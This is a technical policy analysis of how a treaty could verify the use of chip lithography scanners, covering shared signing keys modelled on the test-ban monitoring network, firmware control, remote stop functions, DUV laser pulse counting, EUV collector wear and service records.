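The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network is the nearest working precedent for shared control of signing keys. Its stations record vibrations in the ground and oceans and sample the air for radioactive material. The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures for treaties with many members, and signing at every critical station. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (1997) proposed a key system that spread trust among several parties.

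Crawford and Chadwick describe one such system in detail in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*. They do not name the organisation, but its sensors and membership closely match those of the test-ban network. Its member states would not let the organisation vouch for the data on their behalf, so the designers aimed to prevent any one person from controlling an important step.

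A team generated each new key pair at the station, checked the process, and sent the public key to a central office in messages that the observers had signed. Approval officers at the office verified those signatures. If at least $m$ of the $n$ officers agreed, the office issued a certificate, which the data centre used to check everything the station sent. Some underground and underwater sensors were too limited to produce a standard certificate request, so the observers read out the raw public key and vouched for it.

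The designers considered threshold signatures, in which several parties hold shares of one private key and sign together without ever reassembling it. They rejected them, reasonably at the time. Research from 1996 had shown that as few as two dishonest participants could forge a signature in some of these systems, and that one participant could manipulate the key's creation and learn the whole key. Several governments also wanted an algorithm that nobody could use for encryption, and that algorithm had no practical threshold version. The organisation therefore enforced the $m$-of-$n$ rule through its staff and procedures.

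The arrangement took a lot of people's time. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. The signatures worked, but staff had trouble learning the system, and even those who understood it disliked the burden. At least six contractors around the world had helped specify it.

The network still trains people for this work. CTBTO's notice *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* advertised a course in April 2026 on generating key pairs, requesting certificates and installing them. States nominate these operators, but a fab's operator might be the one cheating, so inspectors from other states should be present whenever a module generates its first key.

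A scanner treaty would also lack the redundancy that made the test-ban system tolerant of mistakes. Crawford and Chadwick attributed much of the trust in their network to its many stations and overlapping measuring techniques, which meant that one compromised station would matter little. No other station can detect what a scanner printed, so a treaty would need stricter control of each scanner's keys and independent meters to provide overlapping measurements.

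### Shared signing, ceremonies and cancelled keys

Cryptographers have since developed practical threshold versions of common signature schemes. These would suit keys that sign rarely, such as the one that certifies new modules. For the records, separate signatures from separate chips are simpler and show which parties signed. An ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever members took part, which would make it harder to assign blame for a false certificate.

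A key ceremony is a scripted meeting where people create an important key in front of witnesses. For a scanner treaty, each state could bring its own computer to generate one share of the certification key, store it on its own smartcard and take it home. At the fab, observers from several states would watch the module generate its key, compare the public key on its screen with the copy in the certificate request, and seal the enclosure before leaving. Filming the ceremony would let absent states check it later.

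The parties also need a way to cancel a key after a theft or break-in. A tamper-responding enclosure does part of this automatically, as in the sensor protocol that Sandia National Laboratories (2019) developed for monitoring equipment. In other cases, somebody has to decide. If one party could cancel a key alone, the host could disown a month of embarrassing records, or a rival could make an honest host's records worthless. If everyone had to agree, a host could keep a stolen key in use. A workable rule would let any party flag a key as suspect but require, say, five of seven to cancel it, effective only from a stated date. Earlier records that witnesses had covered would stay valid unless evidence showed that the theft came before them.

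Cancelling a record-signing key is simple even if the module is offline, because the people who check the signatures can consult a list of cancelled keys. Cancelling someone's authority to send commands to the module is harder. Crawford and Chadwick acknowledged that a station without the latest list might obey a person who had lost authority. They proposed requiring several people to issue the same command, but had not yet implemented this. An offline scanner module should accept commands only during inspections, and only with several current signatures.

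### Firmware-signing keys

Whoever holds the key that signs a device's firmware updates can defeat every other precaution. Suppose two rival states each supply a chip, but one company signs the updates for both. That company, or a government with power over it, could issue an update that makes both chips sign a false count, reveal secrets through their signatures or stop working. The record-signing keys would still be secret, and every signature would still be valid.

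Each party should control the updates for its own chip and nobody else's. A chip that several states rely on should accept an update only if several of them have signed it. The module should also log the new software's fingerprint before running it, so that even an authorised change leaves a trace. It should refuse to return to an older version with a known flaw. A waiting period of perhaps 30 days would give other parties time to examine the update.

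The alternative is to allow no firmware updates. A module that only counts, hashes and signs could be simple enough to run permanent software from read-only memory, which would leave no firmware key to steal. If researchers found a flaw, inspectors would have to replace the modules, which is slow. Permanent software is still the safer choice for the verifier's chip if the design stays small.

The scanner's main software needs regular updates, and the vendor will almost certainly keep the key that signs them. Data from some sensors passes through that software before reaching the module, so a vendor could cause false counts without using a treaty key. A treaty could require the vendor to deposit every update with the verifier before installing it. Measured boot would then reveal any version that had not been deposited. It would not show whether a deposited version contained a hidden function,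 as Volkswagen's later updates did, so experts would need access to the source code and a way to confirm that the installed program was built from it.

### Whether a key holder should be able to stop the scanner

A key could also authorise commands that stop a scanner, and ASML may already have a similar ability. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely shut down EUV machines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* contains an AI-generated summary of the reports. The reports concern EUV machines, so they do not establish that ASML could stop the DUV scanners in Chinese fabs.

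Supporters of a stop function can argue that recording a violation does not prevent it. If diplomats took 90 days to act on a signed log, the example scanner could produce about 11,500 finished wafers in that time. Control over designs would go further, because it could prevent a host from printing AI processors declared as phone chips.

Aarne and Petrie propose such a control for the factories that would make security processors for AI chips. Equipment there "could potentially be locked" to the approved design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other design. The proposal covers factories with one sensitive product and a fixed design. Applying it to chipmaking in general would be much harder, because a fab with many customers handles a steady flow of new designs, each with dozens of masks, and every approval would take time and expose commercial secrets.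 The lock would also have to recognise the mask. If it relied on an identification code, the host could copy an approved code onto another mask.

The main objection to a stop function is that its holder could use it for other purposes. A bloc in a trade dispute could halt a rival's chip industry, and a thief with the key could do the same. If all 343 immersion scanners in the CTS estimate matched the example machine, each day of a general shutdown would reduce output by about 44,000 finished wafers. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in AI chips, where a deliberate flaw in a licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. Baker and colleagues warn more broadly that verification can concentrate information and power.

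A stop function would also weaken the evidence. A host that feared a remote shutdown would have a legitimate reason to cut the module's connection, so the verifier could no longer treat a cut connection as suspicious. For a treaty between rivals, the module should therefore record and report but have no electrical means of stopping the machine. Governments would decide on any sanctions.

An agreed halt to production is different, because the host has already accepted that the scanner will not run. The host would then give up nothing more by accepting a separate lock that opens only when several states approve. This lock should have its own keys, so that a dispute over restarting production does not interrupt the records.

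The table matches key arrangements to kinds of agreement. It assumes that the chips work as designed and that nobody has altered the sensors.

| Type of agreement | Who signs records | Who controls certificates and module firmware | Who could forge a record | Power to stop the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor reports on machines it has sold, without a treaty | Vendor's module | Vendor | Vendor, or a government that compels it | Whatever the vendor already has |
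| Agreement among allies | Host's chip and an agency's chip | Host and agency, each for its own chip | Host and agency together | Possible, if several allies must approve |
| Treaty between two rivals | One chip from each side | Each side, for its own chip | Both sides together | None |
| Treaty among many states | Host's chip and an agency's chip | Host for its own chip; five of seven states for the agency's | Host together with five of the seven | None in the module |
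| Agreed halt at named fabs | As for the matching treaty above, with heartbeats from the idle scanner | As for the matching treaty | As for the matching treaty | Separate lock that several states must agree to open |

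## Counting laser pulses in DUV scanners

Even if many states sign a scanner's records, the verifier still needs a measure of scanner use that does not depend on those records. The laser in a DUV scanner can provide one, because it is a separate machine and has to fire several hundred times to print a single field. EUV scanners make their light differently, so the verifier needs other evidence for them.

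Nobody appears to have proposed using pulse counts to verify a treaty. The facts about lasers below come mostly from laser makers and one laboratory experiment, and the ways of using those facts as evidence are inferences.

### From pulses to exposures

Two companies have dominated the market for DUV lasers: Cymer, an American company that ASML now owns, and Gigaphoton, a subsidiary of Japan's Komatsu. Cymer's annual report for 2010 (*Form 10-K*) explains how the lasers work. A chamber holds a mixture of gases, argon and fluorine for 193 nm light. A short electrical discharge makes their atoms combine into an unstable molecule called an excimer (short for "excited dimer"). The molecule lasts a few nanoseconds and gives off ultraviolet light when it breaks apart. Each discharge produces one pulse of light.

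The strip of light that sweeps each field is called the slit. Liu, Wu and Qin (2008), in *A real-time exposure dose control algorithm for DUV excimer lasers*, give the length of this movement as the field length plus the slit width. The pulse rate and the scanning speed both stay constant during the movement, so the number of pulses in one exposure is

$$n = \frac{f\,(L + s)}{v}$$

where $f$ is the pulse rate, $L$ the field length, $s$ the slit width and $v$ the speed of the wafer. Each point on the wafer receives $fs/v$ of those pulses.

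The scanner cannot cut the number of pulses per point very far, because pulse energy varies. Liu and colleagues ran a 193 nm laser at constant voltage and found that the dose could miss its target by 11.9% even with 100 pulses per point. When a controller measured each pulse and adjusted the next one to compensate, the error fell to 0.89% with 20 pulses and 0.13% with 100. They put the acceptable error at less than 1% for 100 nm features, which are much coarser than those on modern chips, so their equipment needed at least about 20 pulses per point.

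For the example scanner, with a 10 mm slit and a speed of 700 mm a second, the formula gives 6,000 × 43 ÷ 700, or about 370 pulses per exposure. That makes about 35,000 pulses per wafer, 136 million a day and 50 billion a year. The laser fires for about six of the 18 seconds the scanner spends on each wafer.

Published figures support most of these values. Cymer lists its immersion lasers at 6 kHz, and Nikon gives the same field size and number of fields per wafer for its NSR-S635E immersion scanner. The assumed 3,840 wafers a day is below the record of 4,600 reported in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, and well below the 6,000 that the newest machines can exceed according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. The slit width remains an assumption, but an 8 mm slit would reduce the count by only about 5%.

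Speed matters much more. Nikon's scanner moves at 900 mm a second, so it needs fewer pulses for each exposure.

| Case | Pulse rate | Pulses per exposure | Fields per wafer | Pulses per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example scanner, 700 mm a second | 6 kHz | 369 | 96 | 35,400 |
| Nikon NSR-S635E, 900 mm a second | 6 kHz (assumed) | 287 | 96 | 27,500 |
| Simulated wafer in Liu and colleagues' experiment | 4 kHz | 375 | 70 | 26,250 |

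At its advertised 275 wafers an hour and the same 80% running time, the Nikon machine would print 37% more wafers a day than the example scanner but use only 7% more pulses. A verifier would therefore have to measure the pulses per exposure separately for each scanner.

### Chipmakers already pay by the pulse

Cymer has had a commercial reason to count pulses for almost 20 years. In July 2007 it launched OnPulse, a service contract that, according to Photonics Media's *OnPulse Support Service* (2007), replaced separate bills for parts and labour and included 24-hour remote monitoring. A year later the contracts covered more than 900 of Cymer's 3,300 installed lasers, Laser Focus World (2008) reported. Cymer advertised running costs that rose and fell with wafer production.

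Cymer's accounts provide better evidence. According to the 2010 report, Cymer recognised OnPulse revenue each month based on the number of pulses its customers had used. Contracts and service agreements brought in $224.5 million that year, 42% of Cymer's revenue, and $325.0 million in 2012, according to its 2012 *Form 10-K*. Because its OnPulse income depended on the pulse count, Cymer had good reason to keep the count accurate.

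The accounts also suggest that pulse use follows chip production, at least across the industry. Cymer's revenue from parts and service fell by 21% in 2009, which the company attributed to lower pulse use by chipmakers. It rose by 42% in 2010, partly because pulse use recovered. Other causes, including more installed lasers, contributed to the recovery, so these figures do not establish how closely the pulse count follows one scanner's output.

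Cymer's later tools collected more detailed data. An upgrade called OnPulse Plus displayed the laser's performance in real time, and Cymer planned to link the data to individual wafers and chips (Cymer, 2011). By 2015, a tool called SmartPulse could record the laser's behaviour separately for each field (Cymer, 2015). Exposure-level data can therefore exist outside the scanner's own log. However, SmartPulse was a tool for chipmakers, and it is unclear from the announcement whether Cymer kept a copy of the data.

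A treaty could ask the laser maker to send the verifier the monthly pulse count it already uses for billing. The host would have to consent, but the verifier would learn nothing that the supplier doesn't already know. This count would be a good starting point, but Cymer designed its billing for customers who at worst wanted a lower bill. A state trying to evade a treaty could put far more effort into falsifying the count. The host could also end the contract and pay for parts as it needed them. Since Cymer is American, US export controls could cut off both the service and the data.

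### Parts that wear out by the pulse

Laser makers state the life of many parts in pulses, so a scanner that prints more wafers needs new parts sooner. Part replacements therefore give the verifier a second, rougher pulse count. Thomasnet's *ArF light source targets immersion lithography tools* lists replacement intervals for Gigaphoton's GT61A, an older immersion laser with one chamber that makes the pulse (the oscillator) and one that strengthens it (the amplifier). Tsushima gives longer lives for parts in the later GT65A. The last column of the table converts each interval to time at the example scanner's 136 million pulses a day.

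| Part | Rated life in pulses | Time until replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors, GT61A | 12 billion | 88 days |
| Oscillator chamber, GT61A | 20 billion | 147 days |
| Amplifier chamber, GT61A | 30 billion | 221 days |
| Chamber, GT65A | 70 billion | 17 months |
| Line-narrowing module, which restricts the light to a very narrow band of wavelengths, GT65A | 110 billion | 27 months |

Longer-lasting parts give a verifier less evidence. Twenty scanners like the example would use about 50 of the GT61A's oscillator chambers a year, and a host that hid 5% of their exposures would need two or three more than its reported exposures could explain. With chambers that last 70 billion pulses, the twenty scanners would use 14 a year, and hiding the same share would add less than one, which ordinary failures could easily account for.

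A rated life is also only a target. Cymer (2018) reported more than 400 upgrades in a year that extended the life of the chamber and optics and lengthened the time between services by 33%. Most of the upgraded lasers were running past the new target. A verifier who multiplied the number of replaced chambers by their rated life would then undercount the pulses.

Wear on the used parts may give a better pulse count than the number of replacements. A chamber's electrodes erode as it fires, so the maker could estimate its pulses by comparing its wear with that of chambers with known pulse counts. Many worn chambers already go back to the factory. Cymer charged customers less for a new part if they returned the old one, and it refurbished chambers at a plant in South Korea. Some of its warranties also depended on use. No published source gives the accuracy of such a wear estimate. An uncertainty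 of 10% would be 2 billion pulses for a 20-billion-pulse chamber, or about 15 days of the example scanner's work. That would be too rough to check a monthly total but good enough to expose a counter set back by several months.

The method fails if the host keeps its old chambers, moves them between scanners or buys replacements on the grey market.

### Where to read the count

A pulse count read from the scanner itself would add almost nothing to the log. The scanner is the easiest place to get the count because its energy sensor measures every pulse, but its software handles the sensor's readings. A host that had altered the software to hide exposures could hide the pulses too.

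The laser's controller is a better source for the pulse count than the scanner, because its software is separate and a different company may have built it. With a Gigaphoton laser on an ASML scanner, a Japanese company and a Dutch one would each have part of the evidence. If the laser came from Cymer, which ASML owns, one government could put pressure on both suppliers. Either way, the data would cross the host's network on its way out. A Chinese laser maker would be no more independent of a Chinese host than a Chinese scanner maker would be.

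The verifier could instead install its own meter, a coil around the cable that carries current to the laser's discharge chamber. The coil can detect the burst of current that each discharge needs without touching the circuit or the optics. In a laser with two chambers, both discharge for each pulse of light, so the coil should monitor only one. This method could suit existing scanners, as could a tap on the laser trigger. The host could slip the coil off the cable or shield it, so the coil and the cable would need a sealed housing. The host could also connect a second laser that had no coil.

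An optical sensor where the beam enters the scanner would count pulses from any laser. It would have the same drawbacks as a signing sensor in the light path, so it is best built into new scanners.

| Where the verifier reads the count | Weakness it shares with the scanner log | How the host might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's energy sensor | Same sensors and software | Alter the scanner's software |
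| Laser controller | Same network; possibly the same owner | Reset or replace the controller |
| Coil on the discharge cable | Same building and staff | Remove or shield the coil; use another laser |
| Optical sensor at the scanner's entrance | Same building and staff | Block the sensor or route the beam around it |
| Wear of returned parts | Possibly the same vendor | Keep, swap or replace parts privately |

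A meter of either kind could use the same kind of signing module and sealed enclosure proposed for the scanner in earlier sections, but it should have its own key and its own clock. If it relied on the scanner's module for timestamps or signatures, one successful attack on that module would let the attacker falsify both records.

### What loosens the link between pulses and exposures

A laser also fires when the scanner is not printing. In the calibration that Liu and colleagues describe, it fires a set number of pulses at each of three energy levels so that the controller can relate voltage to energy. Lasers also need test firing after repairs or a change of gas. Each minute of continuous firing at 6 kHz uses 360,000 pulses, enough for about ten wafer passes. A host that falsely claimed ten minutes of calibration a day could hide 102 passes, or about three finished wafers.

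The number of pulses also depends on the dose. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each pulse delivered about 0.5 millijoules per square centimetre, so a dose of 20 took 40 pulses at each point and a dose of 50 took 100. Layers with different resists can therefore need different numbers of pulses on the same scanner. If a dose would take too few pulses at full strength, the scanner weakens the beam and uses more.

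Some lasers can also vary their power. Nikon's *Light Source Innovations to Enhance Fab Productivity and Lower Cost of Ownership* (2009), an article by two Cymer managers, describes a laser that can run at 60 to 90 watts, so that a fab can choose the power for each layer. At the same pulse rate, 90 watts puts 50% more energy into each pulse than 60 watts. If the dose limits the scanning speed, the scanner can then move 50% faster and use a third fewer pulses. A host could declare 60 watts, run at 90 and hide up to a third of its exposures without exceeding the expected pulse count. The meter should therefore record pulse energy as well, or the verifier should time enough wafers to know the scanning speed for each layer.

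Upgrades cause the same problem more slowly. ASML says that any scanner in its NXT series can be upgraded to the latest technology, and Raaijmakers (2021) reports that the series went from 175 wafers an hour to 275 and then 295. Some of that gain may come from faster wafer handling, which doesn't change the number of pulses per exposure. But if an upgrade raised the example scanner's speed from 700 to 900 mm a second, and the verifier still expected the old number of pulses, the host could hide 22% of its exposures.

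New lasers can raise the number of pulses per exposure. Wakana describes Gigaphoton's GT80A, which fires at 6.75 kHz, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* mentions a new laser with a higher repetition rate. At 6.75 kHz, the example scanner would use 415 pulses per exposure instead of 369. A host that reported such an upgrade but kept its old laser could hide 11% of its exposures. Inspectors should check the pulse rate after every upgrade, which takes a few seconds with a meter that records the time of each pulse.

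The host may also be able to switch to a laser from another maker. Converge Digest's *Gigaphoton ships new light source* reports that ASML certified Gigaphoton's GT66A for its NXT:2050i scanner, which also runs on Cymer lasers. A legitimate replacement laser would start with a new counter, and a repaired controller might too. Inspectors should record the old count before the change, and the vendor should report the serial numbers of both lasers. If the old counter is missing, the verifier should treat the whole period since its last reading as a gap.

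### Counting bursts

A meter that records when each pulse occurs can avoid most of these problems. The laser fires one burst for each field and pauses while the stage moves to the next. In Liu and colleagues' simulated wafer, each burst of 375 pulses lasted 94 milliseconds and each pause lasted 100. The example scanner would fire 96 bursts per wafer, then pause for longer while the next wafer moved into place. Changing the dose, speed or pulse rate alters the length of a burst, but each exposure still produces one burst.

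A host could try to hide an exposure by keeping the laser firing through the pause with the beam blocked, so that two exposures looked like one burst. At 6 kHz, firing through a pause of that length would add 600 pulses, more than the 369 in the hidden exposure, and would make the burst more than three times the normal length. A calibration run would probably also look different from a wafer, because the scanner has no reason to divide it into 96 equal bursts.

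Burst lengths give a clue to the dose, so the meter could report only the number of bursts, the total number of pulses and any burst outside an agreed range.

### How much a host could still hide

Every exposure on a metered laser uses pulses, so the verifier's difficulty lies in deciding how many extra pulses have an innocent explanation. Suppose the true number of pulses per exposure is $p$, but because of the uncertainties above the verifier would accept any total up to a fraction $t$ higher. If the host hides a share $h$ of its exposures, the share of the hidden exposures that it cannot explain away is

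$$1 - \frac{t\,(1-h)}{h}$$

or zero if this is negative. The table works this out for three tolerances, which are assumptions because nobody has published measurements for this purpose. A tolerance of 10% might suit a verifier with only a monthly pulse total and the host's account of its dose and speed. If inspectors had measured pulses per exposure for each layer, 3% might be realistic. Burst counting could perhaps reach 1%.

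| Share of exposures hidden | Unexplained at 10% tolerance | At 3% tolerance | At 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 43% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 73% | 91% |
| 20% | 60% | 88% | 96% |

A careful host would hide only as much production as the tolerance allows. With twenty scanners like the example, that would be about 230 finished wafers a day at a 10% tolerance, 75 at 3% and 25 at 1%. Better measurements of each scanner would reduce these figures, as would comparison with other meters. More months of data would not, because the host can choose its settings to stay at the favourable end of the range every day.

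These estimates apply only to lasers with a working meter, and they cover only the number of exposures. Pulse counts do not identify products, so a pulse check would show no discrepancy if a host reported every exposure but mislabelled the chips.

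## Using EUV source wear, spare parts and service visits as evidence

EUV scanners make their light without an excimer laser, so the pulse meters proposed for DUV machines would not fit them. But the EUV light source uses up tin and wears out a mirror, and both kinds of scanner need spare parts and visits from engineers. All of this leaves evidence of use, some of it outside the fab. ASML's engineers have described the EUV source in detail, but the idea that its wear could be used to check a treaty is an inference. So is most of what follows about service records, because vendors keep them private.

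The EUV evidence would matter in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other places with EUV fabs. In China, where nobody has shown that an EUV scanner is operating, a verifier would depend on parts and service records for DUV machines.

### How an EUV source works

*Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) explains that an EUV source fires a laser at a stream of tin droplets. The carbon dioxide laser, of more than 20 kilowatts, typically stands on the floor below the scanner, and mirrors carry its beam up to a vacuum vessel. Inside the vessel, a droplet generator melts tin, and gas pressure pushes the liquid through a fine nozzle. Vibration breaks the jet into small drops, which merge into droplets about 27 thousandths of a millimetre across.

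The laser flattens each droplet with one pulse, then turns it into a hot plasma with a stronger one. The plasma gives off 13.5 nm light, which a curved mirror called the collector focuses through a small opening into the scanner. Each mirror after that reflects less than 70% of the light that reaches it, so only about 2% remains after ten reflections. Because so little light is left, a collector that loses a tenth of its reflectivity noticeably slows the machine.

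Tin also damages the collector mirror. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes how ASML uses hydrogen to protect it. Hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure slows the fast tin ions and carries away heat. Hydrogen atoms also combine with tin on the mirror to form a gas, which pumps remove. Some tin still gets through, and the mirror slowly reflects less light.

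Current sources use about 50,000 droplets a second, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. ASML plans to double that rate in a more powerful source by 2030, with three laser pulses for each droplet. The rate already differs between models. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) lists a higher droplet frequency among the changes in the NXE:3800E scanner. A verifier would need to know each machine's rate and check it again after upgrades.

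### Why the droplet rate overstates exposures

The source's controller turns the laser on for each field and off while the stage moves to the next one. The droplets almost certainly keep flowing between fields, because a steady stream needs constant pressure and vibration, and a catcher on the far side of the vessel collects the droplets the laser doesn't hit. Wear on the droplet generator therefore depends on how long the source is ready to print, and wear on the laser depends on how long it prints.

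The NXE:3600D, an earlier model than the NXE:3800E, prints 160 wafers an hour at a standard dose, or one every 22.5 seconds, and each wafer has 96 fields. Fomenkov and colleagues treat 60% as a typical share of time for the laser to be firing, though the share falls as sources get stronger. At 60%, the laser fires for 13.5 seconds per wafer and hits 675,000 droplets, about 7,000 for each exposure.

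Maas and colleagues report that 51 EUV scanners each printed more than half a million wafers in 2022. A scanner that printed exactly half a million would average 1,370 wafers a day and use about 0.9 billion droplets a day to expose them. If its droplet generator never stopped, it would make 4.3 billion a day. An inspector who assumed that every droplet was used for exposure would calculate 6,400 wafers a day, nearly five times the true number and more than twice the record of about 3,000 that ASML had reported by then.

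Counting laser pulses removes most of this error, but the inspector has to account for the two pulses that hit each droplet. The dose also varies between layers, and calibration uses pulses without printing anything, as it does with DUV lasers.

| Quantity | What it tracks | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Droplets or tin | Hours the droplet generator ran | Most droplets may pass while nothing prints |
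| Hydrogen flow | Hours the source vessel was in operation | Flow probably continues while the scanner waits |
| Source-hours counter | Whatever the machine's software defines as running | The host may have altered the software |
| Main laser pulses | Time spent firing | Dose and calibration vary |
| Collector reflectivity | Pulses since the mirror was new | Wear rate varies; the mirror may not be the original |

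Tin and hydrogen are also weak evidence because the host can buy them from many suppliers. Each tin droplet is only 27 thousandths of a millimetre across, and a full day's droplets weigh about 300 grams, so a year's supply is little more than 110 kg. Older sources had to stop for more tin, which left regular breaks in the record, but the NXE:3400C, a 2019 model, takes in tin while it runs. A flow meter on the hydrogen line could still be useful for monitoring a fab that has agreed to shut down, since an idle machine is unlikely to need much hydrogen for months on end.

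### What a collector change can prove

Of the parts that wear out, the collector is the best one to check. It is large, expensive and hard to make, and Fomenkov and colleagues call it arguably the most critical part of the source in terms of lifetime.

The most useful public figure for collector wear comes from Chen's forum post *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. It summarises a 2021 talk in which an ASML engineer said that the collector lost 10% after 200 billion pulses. Chen converted this to about 46 days, the time 200 billion pulses take at 50,000 a second if the laser never pauses. A scanner printing wafers nonstop with the laser on 60% of the time would take 77 days to reach the same wear. The scanner that prints half a million wafers a year would take about seven months.

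ASML does not appear to publish how often fabs replace collectors, and the wear-rate figure is now five years old. One forum reader assumed fabs replace collectors every 46 days. Another pointed out that a fab can keep using a dimmer mirror by slowing the stage to hold the dose constant, until the scanner becomes too slow.

That choice limits what a replacement can prove. If $w$ is the share of reflectivity lost per billion pulses and $L$ is the loss at which the fab changes the mirror, the number of pulses in billions is

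$$N = \frac{L}{w}$$

With $w$ at 0.05%, a collector mirror reaches a 10% loss after 200 billion pulses and, if wear continues at the same rate, a 20% loss after 400 billion. At full brightness, 200 billion pulses would be enough for about 296,000 wafers. A dimmer mirror needs more pulses per exposure, so a fab could print about 280,000 wafers before a 10% loss and 530,000 before a 20% loss. A host that replaced collectors at 20% instead of 10% could therefore print nearly twice as many wafers as it declared and still order the expected number of collectors, though its scanners would run more slowly.

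An inspector who could measure the old collector would know $L$ and no longer have to guess when the fab replaces its mirrors. The wear rate would still be uncertain because it depends on the source's power and on how well the hydrogen cleans the collector. If the rate were known only to within 20%, the wafer total would be uncertain by nearly 60,000, or about six weeks of work for the scanner that exposes half a million wafers a year. Measuring the collector would therefore reveal that a host had doubled its output, but not that it had hidden 5%.

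Collector wear is stronger evidence when a host claims that a scanner did not run at all. Suppose a treaty idles a fab, and inspectors measure each collector's reflectivity at the start and a year later. A loss of several per cent would be hard to explain without plasma in the vessel. The host could swap the collector before the second measurement, so inspectors should record serial numbers and seal the vessel door. Fomenkov gives less than eight hours for a collector swap on the NXE:3400C, so a host could hide one between monthly visits but not between hourly checkpoints.

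### The records a service visit leaves

Both kinds of scanner need regular maintenance. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, say that China's immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it on site. At that rate, the 343 machines in the CTS estimate would need almost 700 visits a year.

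Each visit should leave several records, although vendors do not publish what they keep. The table is inferred from what any such visit requires.

| Record | Who holds it | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch: the fab's request, the dates and the engineer's name | Vendor; the fab's gate log; border records if the engineer came from abroad | Every visit to a named scanner in the past year |
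| Serial numbers of new parts | Vendor; customs | The vendor's parts list, to compare with the labels inside the machine |
| Old parts sent back | Vendor or its repair plant | A wear measurement before anyone refurbishes the part |
| Software updates | Vendor; a signing module, if the scanner has one | The version and date, to compare with the software's fingerprint |
| Counters for wafers, pulses and hours | Vendor's service file | Readings from the start and end of the visit |
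| What the engineers saw | The engineers | A short standard form: machine present, parts familiar, signs of tampering |

These records are best at showing where a scanner is, since a visiting engineer would notice a missing machine. They are weaker evidence of output. The example DUV scanner could make about 23,000 finished wafers between two visits, and the engineer reads counters from software that the host may have altered. Comparing those counters with the laser's own count and with wear on the old parts would make them more useful.

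An inspector should get the vendor's list of visits before asking the host about downtime. If the host declared a three-day repair in March but the vendor sent nobody and shipped no parts, the host has to explain who did the work. Asking the host first would let it prepare an account that matched the vendor's records.

One advantage of EUV machines is that companies other than ASML also hold records. According to heise online, Zeiss supplies the optics and Trumpf the lasers and amplifiers. Both are German, so a replacement laser part could leave a record with a company that ASML does not own and the Dutch government does not regulate.

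The engineers' observations are the most sensitive record. If engineers report to a foreign inspectorate, the host may treat them as spies and restrict what they see, and local employees would face greater risks than visitors. The standard form should therefore be public, and the host should receive a copy of each completed form. The vendor also needs the host's legal consent to share service data. China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Sharing service data against a customer's wishes might bring similar penalties, so the treaty should authorise it.

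### Parts and engineers from outside the vendor

All of this assumes that parts and engineers come from the vendor, and in China they increasingly do not. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* relays a Financial Times report that several leading fabs, including some run by SMIC, have upgraded their immersion scanners. The fabs bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems on secondary markets, some from dismantled machines outside China and others from suppliers in legal grey areas. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, installed the parts. Under the rules at the time, ASML could do basic maintenance but not upgrades that substantially improved performance.

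These upgrades deprive a verifier of a dispatch record and a parts order that would otherwise exist. They also change the machine, so a verifier who relies on ASML's specification will have the wrong speed and the wrong number of pulses per exposure.

An inspector who can look inside the scanner may still find evidence of outside work, such as a stage with a serial number that ASML never shipped to that fab. This is not evidence of hidden production, because fabs also have a commercial reason to upgrade and, as Tom's Hardware notes, it is difficult to tell an ordinary replacement from an improvement. A treaty could allow third-party work but require the host to declare it, so that an undeclared part would be a violation whatever its purpose.

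Stockpiles are a separate problem. An inspector who wants to know how many parts a host used can apply the method that nuclear inspectors use for uranium:

$$\text{parts used} = \text{opening stock} + \text{deliveries} - \text{closing stock}$$

The vendor can supply delivery records, but only the host knows its opening stock. If the host understates that stock by ten collectors or laser chambers, it can use ten without anyone noticing. It can also hide its use of parts from the grey market or from dismantled scanners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Every stored scanner is also a complete set of spares, so inspectors should count both parts and stored machines when the treaty starts. As with laser chambers, measuring wear on the used parts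 avoids the problem, wherever the host bought them.

Foreign vendors have no records of Chinese-made scanners, such as Aishengna's, and SMIC has already tested a domestic immersion machine. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* (2026, in Vietnamese) puts China's capacity at about five DUV machines a year but gives no source. If that is right, China would need almost 70 years to match the 343 it imported, so for now these machines are a small part of the problem. But five scanners that performed as well as the example could support 640 finished wafers a day, and the capacity will probably grow.

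For these machines, verification would have to start at the factory. Inspectors could register each scanner as it left and follow it to a declared fab. Watching the gate would work better at the factory than at a fab, because a scanner is too big to hide in a bag. This approach would require China to open its scanner makers to inspection, and those companies have more reason than most to fear industrial spying.

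### The MATCH Act

The US Congress may soon restrict the service visits that much of this evidence depends on. A 27 March draft of the House's *MATCH Act* (2026) would direct American officials to press allied governments to require licences for servicing equipment at listed Chinese fabs, and to deny those licences as a matter of policy. If the allies did not comply, the United States would extend its own controls to foreign machines that contain American technology. The restrictions cover all fabs of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*).

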